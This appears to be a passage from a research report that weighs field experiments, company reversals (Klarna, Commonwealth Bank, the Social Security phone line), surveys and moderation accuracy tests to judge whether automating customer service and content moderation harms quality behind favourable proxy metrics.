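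Agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, so these figures understate the effect of using them. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because agents with poor ratings used the assistant more. Ni and colleagues instead divide the effect of access by the increase in usage that access produced. For ratings this is:

0.042 ÷ 0.228 = 0.184 points

The result applies to agents who used the assistant because they were given access to it, and it rests on the assumption that access affected outcomes only through use. Ratings and speed did not measurably change among agents who had access but never used the assistant, which supports that assumption. The effect of use on repeat contact is still zero.

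Ni and colleagues convincingly explain why satisfaction improved but resolution did not. Alibaba's rules on what agents could offer stayed the same throughout. An assistant can explain sooner and more politely why an order doesn't qualify for a refund, but the customer still doesn't get the money. When a company's policy is what leaves problems unsolved, changing who talks to the customer won't help much. The autonomous agent worked within similar rules, which may partly explain why its effect on repeat contact was also small.

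The assistant also saved customers some work. They uploaded fewer pictures as evidence, wrote shorter messages, and more often replied with a simple confirmation.

### The most skilled agents

The average gain was small, but the effects varied widely between agents. Ni and colleagues ranked the agents by their ratings in the four weeks before the trial and divided them into fifths. The table shows the effect of access to the assistant on each fifth.

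| Agents by earlier ratings | Time to identify issue | Chat duration | Rating | Repeat contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.6% | −5.9% | +0.812 | 0.0 points* |
| Second fifth | −11.0% | −1.6%* | +0.185 | −0.1 points* |
| Middle fifth | −11.5% | −2.3% | +0.076 | −0.2 points* |
| Fourth fifth | −7.4% | +0.3%* | −0.024* | −0.3 points* |
| Top fifth | −4.0% | +1.3%* | −0.283 | +0.9 points |

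*Not statistically significant.

The best agents identified the issue faster with the assistant, but their chats were no shorter, their ratings fell, and slightly more of their customers contacted support again. A company that judged the assistant by how quickly agents identified the issue would have seen an improvement in every group, including the best agents, whose service got worse.

The rating effects are probably exaggerated for both the lowest-rated and highest-rated agents. Treated agents in the lowest fifth went from an average of 2.18 to 2.98, while those in the top fifth slipped from 4.01 to 3.85. But each agent's starting average rested on about 37 ratings, which varied so widely that luck alone would typically shift the average by about 0.3 points. The top fifth therefore included agents who had just had a lucky month, and the bottom fifth included unlucky ones, so both groups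 would have drifted back towards the middle without any AI.

Comparing treated agents with untreated agents in the same fifth would remove this drift. The published regressions adjust for changes over time that affect all agents alike, but they list no separate trend for each fifth. The estimated gain for the lowest fifth (0.812) is almost identical to the raw change in its ratings (0.797), which suggests that some of the drift remains.

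The rise in repeat contact is less open to this objection, because Ni and colleagues sorted agents by ratings, not by how often customers returned. The rise is small next to an overall rate of 38%, but it fits with what happened inside the chats. When the top agents used the assistant, they took 8.6% longer to respond over the whole chat, and the delays came in the later stages, after the assistant's part was over. Most of the extra repeat contact came within ten minutes of the chat's end, as one might expect if customers felt that the agent had left them waiting.

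Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked well for the most skilled agents. These agents spent more time away from a given chat, and about half the time they switched, they went to the opening stage of another customer's chat. There is little sign that they trusted the AI too much, since they used it in 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the lowest fifth. They were also all fairly new to the job, so "most skilled" here means the best of the recent recruits.

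*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides similar evidence from a different company. It followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their firm introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled agents got slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. This is the strongest evidence here that AI can raise productivity in customer support, because the study counted resolved issues and not just closed conversations. However, agents still did the work, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen without them.

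### Faster replies to problems that nobody fixed

Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas tested another assistant over a year, with 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations. According to *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, the company gave agents access on many different dates, and the researchers checked whether the timing was random. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that agents with the AI replied 22% faster and that their messages scored higher for empathy, information and solutions, with new agents gaining the most.

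The benefit depended on why the customer had got in touch. Customers who wanted to cancel a subscription became noticeably more positive, since the AI helped agents find out what was wrong and suggest alternatives. Customers with a repeated complaint became hardly any more positive, because their problems came from the company's operations, such as deliveries that kept going wrong, and kinder messages couldn't fix those. These complaints are another example of failure demand, which faster replies make cheaper to handle but don't eliminate.

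When a chatbot had already failed a customer and a human agent then replied very quickly, the customer suspected that they were still talking to a bot. In those cases, a slower reply improved the customer's mood. A deployer that sets one response-time target for all its agents would therefore push them to reply too quickly to customers its chatbot had already failed.

### Automation that held up or improved the service

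In one field experiment, automation improved the service while the usual proxy metrics got worse. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Voice-based AI in call center customer service*, studied a large telecommunications company that replaced its automated phone menu with an AI that callers could speak to. At first, callers spent longer with the machine and asked for a human more often. The rise in requests for a human was temporary, and complaints fell and stayed lower. A manager who watched the deflection rate, the share of calls handled without a human, might have scrapped the system early on.

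For simple requests, complaints fell among both experienced and inexperienced callers. For complex requests, complaints fell as customers got used to the system. The benefit was larger for older customers. When the software misheard people, both complaints and requests for a human rose. The AI had replaced another machine, and many phone menus are easy to improve on. The experiment is good evidence that replacing an automated system with a better one can reduce complaints, but it doesn't show that either system can match a person.

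Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, compared AI with people more directly by randomly assigning visitors on 20 websites to an AI sales agent or the site's own staff between May and September 2026. The AI said it was an AI and could pass customers to a person on request. Among visitors who started a chat, 11.26% of those assigned to the AI and 11.20% of those assigned to staff bought, booked or became a sales lead. Satisfaction was 4.42 out of five with the AI and 4.43 with staff, and a conversation cost $0.06 with the AI and $3.40 with staff.

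This evidence for substitution is less impressive because Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that sells the agent, and the study had no public registration or independent statistical review. The paper also gives two different thresholds for how much worse the AI could do and still count as equal to people, 10% in the methods and 7% in the results, although the AI passed both. Visitors could see whether they were about to chat with an AI or a person, so the people who started a chat may have differed between the groups.

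Even if the result holds for sales, it may not apply to support. A seller can see a purchase in the shop's own records within minutes and has a strong incentive to check. It is much harder to tell whether a complaint was resolved, and the customer is already annoyed when the conversation begins.

### Whether lower ratings mean a worse service

Whether the Taobao agent made the service worse depends partly on how far one can trust ratings and repeat contact.

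The repeat contact rate is the share of problems left unsolved multiplied by the share of customers with unsolved problems who come back. If half of all problems remain unsolved and 86% of those customers return, the rate is 43%. If the AI leaves 55% unsolved but puts off enough customers that only 78% return, the rate is still about 43%. Nothing in the trial shows that this happened. But customers who rate a service almost a point lower may well be less willing to try it again, so steady repeat contact is weaker evidence of equal resolution when ratings fall.

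Customers may give good ratings to a service that has failed them. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, tested fourteen AI phone systems on simulated calls to an electricity company. In 2,072 calls, the simulated caller judged that its request had been met, but the system had failed in 54% of them. For example, a system might confirm a payment without recording the right amount. Real callers would have found out only when the next bill arrived, long after giving their rating.

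That test shows that ratings can be wrong in either direction. A system that solves the problem in an irritating way can get a low rating, and one that is pleasant but fails to solve it can get a high rating. The test doesn't show how often real customers are misled. The researchers work for the company whose platform ran the simulation, and they deliberately chose difficult tasks, with two to four requests in each call.

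The Taobao agent probably did make the service worse for the customers it dealt with. They liked it clearly less, and if resolution changed at all, it more likely fell than rose. The loss was mostly in their experience, however, and some customers might accept that in return for an answer in half the time. A deployer could reasonably decide that the saving was worth it, but the unchanged overall average would not be good evidence that quality was unaffected.

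A better test would separate what the AI says from how people feel about talking to an AI. One registered experiment, *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, is designed to do this by having each student work through 30 scenario cards, half with a human agent and half with an AI, without knowing which is which. If the students still prefer the human, it can't be because they were told which agent was the AI. But students acting out a scenario have no refund at stake, so they may be more patient than real customers.

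### What short trials of older systems can't show

Wang and colleagues published their results in May 2026, 21 months after the trial, and language models had improved a lot by then. A current system would probably solve more of the problems that led to technical escalations, and might detect frustration sooner, so the size of the effects is a poor guide to what a deployer should expect today. But some of the causes have less to do with the model. Better software won't by itself change a refund policy, and an average will still obscure what happens to a small group of customers.

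Seventeen days is also too short to see how people adapt. In the telecoms experiment by Wang, Huang and colleagues, the extra demand for human staff faded and customers learned to use the system for complex requests. A trial that stopped early would have recorded the extra demand but missed part of the benefit. Customers might get used to the Taobao agent in the same way, or they might learn to bypass it by typing "human" in their first message.

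Wang and colleagues warn that people who only supervise an AI may gradually lose the skill to step in, and that constantly dealing with angry customers could wear them out. Neither effect would show up in a two-and-a-half-week trial of workers who still handled most chats themselves. The trial is even less informative about companies that used AI to shrink their workforce, as Klarna did.

Longer trials could answer some of these questions, but Alibaba didn't keep a holdout group after either experiment. It gave the assistant to all its agents on 20 February 2024 and the autonomous system to all its workers on 1 September, each time on the day after that experiment ended.

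## Company reversals and surveys in customer service

Most companies that automate customer service don't publish experiments like Alibaba's. Outsiders mostly learn about the results from company announcements, and less often from staff, an auditor or a public reversal. Klarna, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the US Social Security Administration all announced good results. Klarna's chief executive later qualified the company's success, a union disputed the bank's figures, and a senator asked for an audit of the agency's figures.

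### Klarna

In early 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna introduced a customer service assistant that runs on OpenAI's models. After a month, Klarna announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million gain from the assistant. It also reported that Klarna was nearing profitability and considering a stock market listing, which gave the company a reason to publicise good news.

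Those figures are proxy metrics, but Klarna also published measures of quality, so it would be unfair to say that it looked only at cost. In its announcement, carried by FF News as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11.

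Klarna didn't explain which customers it was comparing. If the assistant took the easier problems and left staff with the harder ones, service could have gotten worse even if customers were equally satisfied with both.

The assistant's ratings also came disproportionately from customers who were willing to talk to it. In Sequoia Capital's 2024 interview *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, Siemiatkowski estimated that about 30% of customers didn't use the assistant, most commonly because they typed "Agent" as soon as the chat began. He thought that bad experiences with older chatbots had put many of them off.

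The interview also suggests other reasons for the improvements. Human agents often ran several chats at once, which left customers waiting between messages, and Siemiatkowski considered instant replies the assistant's biggest advantage. Klarna had rewritten poor manuals so that the assistant could follow them, which also helped its human agents. Some of the fall in repeat inquiries may have come from the better manuals, which Klarna could have written without AI.

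In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had weighed too heavily in how Klarna organised its service, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports the remark and a plan to ensure that customers could always reach a person. Quality probably did decline, since a chief executive has little reason to invent a decline. But in the quoted remarks he doesn't give a figure for it or say which customers it affected.

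The remedy was to invest in human support. That would make sense if the assistant was handling simple questions well while customers with harder problems struggled to get good help. The writer Gergely Orosz tested the assistant in 2024 and found it "underwhelming" because it recited the documentation and quickly passed the conversation to staff, though it didn't make things up. An assistant like that does limited harm if there are enough good staff to take over.

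Klarna's change of course was also smaller than the headlines implied. The company kept the assistant and added human agents, starting with two freelancers who could choose their hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. A spokesperson told Ivanova that, apart from hiring these freelancers, Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left, and added that "we're very much still AI-first".

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

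In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. According to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Staff told their union that calls were rising. In *WIN*, a statement to members, the Finance Sector Union alleges that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union also accused the bank of refusing to disclose its call volumes, and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

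In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The 45 workers could stay, move to another job at the bank or leave with a payment.

In its statement, the bank admits a mistake about staffing but doesn't mention rising calls, overtime or any fault in the bot. The union says managers admitted they had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for months. That may be true, but it is the union's account of what managers said.

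Both sides could have been right about the calls. If the bot answered 2,000 calls a week that staff used to take, but customers made 3,000 more calls a week than before, staff would have had 1,000 extra calls to answer. A bank can't work out how many staff it needs just from the number of calls its bot handles, because demand can grow at the same time. The bot might have caused some of the growth by sending people away without an answer, but neither side published evidence of that.

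Even if accurate, the claimed reduction in calls looks small for 45 jobs. It equals about nine calls per person per working day, which would fill a full-time job only if the calls were very long or the staff had a lot of other work. The bank may have expected the bot to take more calls later.

The case is good evidence that a deployer can misjudge how much work a bot has removed, but weak evidence about service quality, because neither the bank nor the union published figures on whether callers got their problems solved. The union's members knew how busy they were, but their workload doesn't show how well the bot served callers it didn't pass on to them. The 45 jobs were also less than 2% of the bank's roughly 2,400 contact-centre staff, so the bank was not trying to run the service without people.

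### The US Social Security phone line

The Social Security Administration pays retirement, disability and survivors' benefits to about 75 million people. In April 2025 it added an AI bot to its national phone line. Frank Bisignano became commissioner in May and promised to bring waiting times below ten minutes. By August, he was announcing that callers had waited an average of eight minutes in July (Luhby, *Social Security says agents answer the toll-free phone line in 8 minutes*).

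The claim relied on the average speed of answer, a metric described in *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General. The clock starts when a caller who has asked for an employee joins the queue. If the expected wait is over five minutes, the system offers to call the person back. Anyone who accepts the first offer counts as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes.

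In the 2025 fiscal year, which ended that September, employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who stayed on hold and made 23.8 million callbacks. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) gives the average time on hold as 59 minutes. Counting every callback as zero gives:

(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) / 33.1 = 16.6 minutes

This is close to the 15 minutes that the agency reported for the year. The audit puts the average wait for a callback at 108.6 minutes, and including it gives:

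(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 108.6) / 33.1 = 95 minutes

The second figure is a better estimate of how long people waited to speak to someone, but it makes the service sound worse than it was for those who could do other things until the phone rang.

Calls that the bot handles don't enter the average, because those callers never join the queue for an employee. Government Executive (2025) reported that some officials feared the agency had begun measuring the time to reach the bot, but the inspector general's description of the metric doesn't support that fear. The bot can still legitimately lower the average by answering simple questions, which shortens the queue for everyone else.

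#### What the audit found

The inspector general investigated at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren, whose staff had made more than 50 test calls. Her office reported that over half of the calls never reached a person and that the rest took an average of 102 minutes. The auditors recalculated the agency's monthly figures from its phone data and concluded that the figures were accurate and the service had improved. The longer waits, which the agency had stopped publishing, also improved.

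| | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 13 min | 30 min | 7 min |
| Average wait on hold | 51 min | 100 min | 19 min |
| Average wait for a callback | 109 min | 152 min | 62 min |
| Calls abandoned in the queue | 1.6 million | 3.4 million | 0.9 million |

Between October and September, the average speed of answer fell by 45%, the wait for a callback by 43% and the wait on hold by 63%. The metric therefore reflected the improvement fairly well but was very misleading about how long people waited. Similarly, the English emergency departments made real progress, but the official figure overstated it.

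Much of the improvement coincided with extra staff. The phone line lost 13% of its employees between October and June. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office workers to the phones each day, and the average speed of answer dropped from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in a month. Time on hold fell from about 65 minutes to 22. The bot had been running since April, so it can't easily explain the sudden change. The inspector general, however, credits both the new phone system and the staff.

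Those workers had been taken off other work. A union leader told Luhby that claims specialists in New York also had to help visitors with Social Security cards and changes of address. The agency said that service in its field offices was largely unchanged, but the inspector general didn't check that claim.

#### The callers whom the bot served

The agency also said that it had served 68 million callers, 65% more than the year before. Automation accounts for most or all of that growth. It handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal year 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal year 2025, an increase of about 31 million over the year. A 65% increase in the total would be only about 27 million, which would mean that employees served fewer people than before. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* gives a lower total for 2024, which would put the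 increase at 36 million.

The automated count is too high. Until April 2025 the agency counted every response from the automated system, so a person who asked two questions in one call could count as two people served. The agency corrected the method starting in May, but its annual total still includes the counts from the earlier months.

A more serious weakness is that callers counted as "served" may not have been helped. The agency separately counts callers who hang up before giving a response or completing a task, but a caller who hears an irrelevant answer and hangs up would presumably still count as served. The bot draws on answers to 74 common questions, and KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes a caller who asked how to prevent overpayments and kept getting generic replies. A former chief information officer told KFF Health News that the previous administration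 had held back a similar bot until it could clean up the information behind it.

AARP, an organisation for older Americans, called Social Security's phone line about 25 times and found that the bot couldn't answer some basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. The test can't show how often the bot fails, and AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* calls it unscientific. The article also quotes a legal-aid lawyer in Philadelphia whose clients had been cut off once the bot treated their questions as answered. The lawyer also said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch.

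The agency could find out more by asking callers. It already surveys people who have spoken to an employee, and 87% of respondents said their problem was resolved on the first contact. Callers who deal only with the automated system can't take that survey. The agency reviews transcripts of their calls and collects comments through its website, but it has no comparable resolution rate for the 37% of calls that automation handled.

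Another 25 million or so calls ended without any service, and the waiting times don't include them. Some callers hung up or got a busy signal. Others asked for a callback, but the agency cancelled any callbacks it hadn't made by the end of the day.

#### The agency's reply and its later figures

The Social Security Administration presented the audit as a vindication. Its *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) describes the drop from 30 minutes to seven as a fall in "average wait time". Warren told Nextgov that Bisignano had lied about waiting times. The auditors found that the agency had calculated its metric correctly. But a person who waited an hour for a callback would not call that a wait of zero minutes, so Warren was right to object to the wording.

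In July 2025 the agency had also removed hold and callback times, which would have made this clear, from its performance page. Bisignano had told lawmakers that the waiting times were "discouraging" and might put people off calling. That is a reasonable worry about a live display of two-hour waits, but it doesn't justify withholding the monthly averages.

The reported figures kept improving in 2026. *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes for the year, with automation and call routing handling 40% of calls. It also reports six months without busy signals and the highest answer rate in over a decade. In August, the Social Security Administration (2026) had reported an average of 0.6 minutes for July.

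An average of 0.6 minutes could mean that employees answered almost everyone within a minute, or that 97% of callers took a callback and the other 3% held for 20 minutes. At a hearing in June, Bisignano confirmed that callbacks still counted as zero-minute waits and said that they generally took less than 30 minutes, according to 401(k) Specialist's *Social Security’s Bisignano Reports ‘Record Low’ Wait Times, Yet Lawmakers Say Different*. His figure contradicts the audit only if both cover the same period, and callbacks may well have become faster since the audit. Publishing callback times again would show whether they have.

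The starting point has also changed. The annual performance report gives the average for the 2024 fiscal year as 27.6 minutes, but in May 2026 the Social Security Administration (2026) gave it as 42 minutes, which according to the audit was the peak for a single month. The 6.6 minutes that the agency was then reporting is an 84% reduction from 42 minutes and a 76% reduction from 27.6 minutes. The improvement is large in both cases, so the agency gained little by exaggerating it.

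### Surveys of managers

Surveys cover many more organisations than these three cases, but they record what managers say about their own decisions. In the most relevant survey, Gartner, which sells research and advice to companies, asked 275 customer service leaders about staffing. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21% said their organisations had cut human agents because of AI. Those organisations had cut an average of 16.7% of the workforce over 18 months. Averaged across all 275, ignoring differences in size, the reduction is about 3.5%.

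Going by managers' accounts, large-scale substitution was therefore still uncommon in late 2026. In an earlier Gartner survey of 321 leaders, in October 2025, 20% reported making cuts, almost the same share as in the newer survey. But 45% of the leaders in the newer survey reported a hiring freeze, which can shrink a workforce without anyone calling it a cut because of AI.

Only 7% said their organisations had rehired people after earlier reductions, and another 11% planned to. Even if all the organisations that rehired had cut jobs because of AI, they would make up a third of those that made such cuts. The true share may be lower, because the reported wording refers to "previous reductions" in general. Gartner's analysts see the results as support for their prediction that half the companies that cut service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. The results are compatible with that prediction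 but fall well short of confirming it.

A survey of 2,000 hiring managers by Robert Half, a recruitment company, found much more rehiring. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that about 29% of companies in the survey had refilled the same roles they had eliminated. The survey covered many kinds of work, and the rate was highest in finance, at 44%. Asked what had gone wrong, 38% of the managers said they had underestimated the need for human quality control, and 35% were disappointed by the productivity gains.

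The two surveys differ too much in their questions and respondents for the gap between 7% and 29% to mean much. Robert Half also earns money when companies hire, so it benefits from a report that companies regret cutting jobs. That interest may influence which questions the firm asks and which results it promotes, but it doesn't make the answers false.

News coverage can also present forecasts as findings. TechSpot's subheading refers to studies that find "up to 50%" of companies rehiring or regretting their decision. The 50% figure seems to come from predictions by Gartner and Forrester, another research firm, while the surveys in the article found about a third or less.

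### Surveys of customers

A customer survey can reach people whom a company's own figures miss, including those who gave up. In August 2024, Gartner (2024) reported that only 14% of customer service issues are fully resolved in self-service. It had surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023, before Klarna announced its assistant and almost three years before the newest systems now in use.

The 14% is a success rate for all self-service, including older tools such as help pages, and not for AI agents alone. Gartner found that 73% of customers used self-service at some point. If the 14% covers all issues, including those of customers who never tried self-service, the success rate among those who did would be about 19%, which is still low. Even when customers described their issue as "very simple", self-service fully resolved it only 36% of the time.

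An older survey is more informative about chatbots because it reports results by type of problem. Gartner (2023) surveyed 497 customers between December 2022 and February 2023 and found that chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Today's systems should do considerably better on both, but the gap is still a reason not to judge a chatbot by its overall resolution rate alone.

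In 2026, Parloa, a company that sells AI service agents, commissioned a survey of 1,001 American adults. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, reports that more than half said they had tried to get around a chatbot. The most common choice for the worst part of customer service was "talking to a bot that doesn't understand me" (25.9%), slightly ahead of long hold times (22.8%). Because that option describes a failing bot, choosing it doesn't necessarily mean rejecting bots in general. 85% of respondents said they would be likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten.

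Both results suit a company that wants to sell a better bot, but they are plausible and fit the results from Taobao, where customers gave the AI low ratings even when they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Survey answers about switching companies are less reliable, because saying you would switch is easier than spending an afternoon moving a bank account.

The coverage exaggerated the survey's findings. The article's summary line says that most Americans resort to shouting "human" or "person", but its text says that 43.9% of those who try to avoid the bot do so. If a little over half of people try to avoid it, roughly a quarter of Americans resort to shouting.

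### Why reversals are a poor guide to failure rates

Journalists are more likely to report that a company has rehired its staff than that its chatbot works as planned. Suppose 1,000 companies automate their customer service, and 900 of the projects succeed and 100 fail. If the press covers 10% of the failures and 1% of the successes, readers will see ten stories about failure and nine about success. They might conclude that about half of these projects fail, when only 10% do.

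Some failures never come to light, which creates a bias in the other direction too. At the Commonwealth Bank, staff were still answering the phones, and their union could take the bank to a tribunal. At Social Security, a senator could ask for an audit, and the auditors could recalculate the agency's figures from its own data. A private company that has already dismissed its agents and measures only containment may have nobody left who would notice a decline, let alone publicise it. Nobody knows whether successes or failures are more likely to stay hidden, so a collection of reversals can't provide even a rough failure rate.

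Rehiring is also ambiguous because a company may take people back for reasons other than a failed AI, such as growth, the loss of too many other employees, or a union's objections. Conversely, a company that has saved a lot of money may knowingly keep a service that solves fewer problems, and a survey about rehiring would not distinguish it from a company whose chatbot works well.

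## Accuracy tests and platform reports in content moderation

Social media platforms publish far more about their automated decisions than Klarna or the Commonwealth Bank did. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes enforcement figures twice a year, and European Union law requires large platforms to publish error rates for their software. But most of these figures combine the work of software and people, so they can't show which makes more mistakes. Researchers can find that out by testing both on the same posts.

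### What Meta has disclosed about its tests

Meta says it has run such tests and its AI did better. In November 2026 it told the Guardian that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the statement, in which Meta attributes the figures to "the latest tests". Meta had already given the same figures to the Financial Times, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

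Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes how the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before the model acts on real posts. Meta deploys the model only after it has consistently beaten the current methods. This rule is sensible, but neither this description nor the statement gives the number of posts tested, the results by language, or the source of the labels used as correct answers. Neither indicates that serious mistakes count for more than trivial ones, so deleting a harmless joke and deleting footage of a war crime may each have counted as one mistake.

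An average can also hide large differences between policies. In March, Meta (2026) reported that one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, while making over 60% fewer mistakes. If the 13% were a simple average over five policy areas, including this one, the other four would have improved by little more than 1% on average, and the AI might have done worse than people in some of them. Meta may have calculated its average differently, but nobody outside the company can tell without a breakdown.

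### How a lower error rate can produce more mistakes

Even if the 13% is right, it doesn't follow that fewer people will suffer from mistakes. In an invented example, human reviewers make 10 million decisions and get 5% of them wrong:

10,000,000 × 0.05 = 500,000 mistakes

The platform then switches to software with an error rate 13% lower, which is 4.35%. Each decision now costs very little, so the platform checks twice as many posts:

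20,000,000 × 0.0435 = 870,000 mistakes

The software is more accurate but makes 370,000 more mistakes. If the mistakes are all wrongful removals, many more people lose posts that broke no rule. With this improvement in accuracy, the number of mistakes rises if volume grows by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 0.87 = 1.149).

Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that if the company acts on more content, the number of wrongful removals rises even when accuracy is stable. According to Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Meta put that number at about 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025, or more than half a million a day across the two platforms.

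More mistakes in total don't necessarily make the service worse. In the example, the software also makes 19.1 million correct decisions, compared with the reviewers' 9.5 million, and some of the additional correct decisions will stop threats or scams that nobody would otherwise have reviewed. But the people who benefit are mostly different from those who lose their posts, so a platform needs to report both the number of correct decisions and the number of mistakes.

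### Tests by outside researchers

Independent tests have been less favourable to AI. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared professional reviewers with multimodal models, which can process images as well as text. The task was brand safety, which means deciding whether advertisers would object to appearing next to a piece of content. The study scored both by F1, a combination of precision P (the share of flagged items that deserved a flag) and recall R (the share of deserving items that got one):

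F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The human reviewers had a higher F1 score in every category, but Google's Gemini models had recall consistently above 0.90. The paper recommends using AI as a first filter, with people checking its results. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably narrow the gap.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested software on tweets in several languages. For each language, it tested the best of the widely used open-source models and Perspective, a commercial service. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without labelled examples. In every language, full automation would have either removed a large amount of harmless content or missed a substantial share of the hate speech.

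This is partly because hate speech is rare. Suppose 5,000 of a million posts are hateful, and the software catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It removes 4,000 hateful posts and 9,950 harmless ones, so 71% of its removals are wrong. A stricter threshold might cut the wrongful flags to 0.1% but catch only 40% of the hate speech. Then a third of removals would be wrong, and 3,000 hateful posts would stay up. A model can therefore have high accuracy across all posts even when many of its removals are wrong.

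The same software was much more useful for choosing which tweets people should review. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of its scores, so a reviewer who started from the top would find them far faster than by reading at random. The study simulated this kind of review, ranking tweets by their score and their engagement in the first ten minutes. Roughly 1,000 moderators achieved a high level of protection in German, but comparable protection in Arabic required at least ten times as many.

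Language differences like these matter for Meta's claim. The company says its newer systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, and that it previously covered about 80 languages. That is a large gain, but a system that covers a language can still misclassify posts written in it. If the 13% comes mainly from English posts, it is weak evidence of how the systems will affect people who write in Arabic.

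Context can be just as difficult to judge within a single language. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined reclaimed slurs, insulting words that members of the insulted group use among themselves without hostility. One model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs in the test as harmful. Its agreement with human annotators was no better than chance, and worse for some of the slurs. The other models did better, but models designed for moderation did not consistently outperform general-purpose ones. An automated system that made the same error as WildGuard would do the most harm to the people whom a rule against slurs should protect.

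None of these studies tested the systems that Meta uses, and Meta trains its models on its own rules. Meta's claim could therefore be true on average even though the outside results are right. The studies do show where an average improvement is most likely to hide a decline.

### YouTube's switch to automated removal in 2020

Platform records cover millions of real decisions but usually lack a comparison group. In an early example from 2020, YouTube let software remove more videos without human review when the pandemic kept many of its reviewers out of the office. By YouTube's figures, removals rose from about 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second. Appeals roughly doubled, from about 166,000 to 325,000, and reinstated videos almost quadrupled, from about 41,000 to 161,000.

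The overturn rate therefore rose from about a quarter to a half. As a share of all removals, reinstatements doubled from 0.7% to 1.4%, which suggests that the software made more mistakes, not just that more people complained. YouTube had expected this and chosen to remove too much rather than too little while it was short of reviewers. By September it was giving human reviewers a larger role again.

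Software in 2020 was much less capable than today's language models, so YouTube's error rates are out of date, but the episode still shows how a removal count can mislead. Anyone who measured safety by removals would have concluded that YouTube's performance nearly doubled while half its reviewers were at home.

### Meta's figures after it cut back automation

Meta cut back its automated moderation in January 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that scanning for every kind of violation had caused "too many mistakes", according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta kept scanning for illegal and severe material, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, but for lesser violations it would rely more on users to report a post first. It also switched off some error-prone systems and required more certainty before removing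 content.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. The table shows Meta's later reports on mistakes alongside the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, the category that changed most.

| Period | Mistakes | Prevalence of graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change in prevalence |
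|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 1 to 2 in 10 removals | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | US mistakes halved | About 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | US mistakes down over 75% | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | Up to 1 in 10 removals | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Late 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
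| Spring 2026 | About 1 in 11 removals | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

At first, Meta seems to have avoided many wrongful removals with little added harm. US moderation mistakes fell by half in the first quarter, while the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose by only about 0.01 percentage points, or 100,000 extra views per billion. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) then reported that the company's efforts to reduce mistakes had let through more graphic content.

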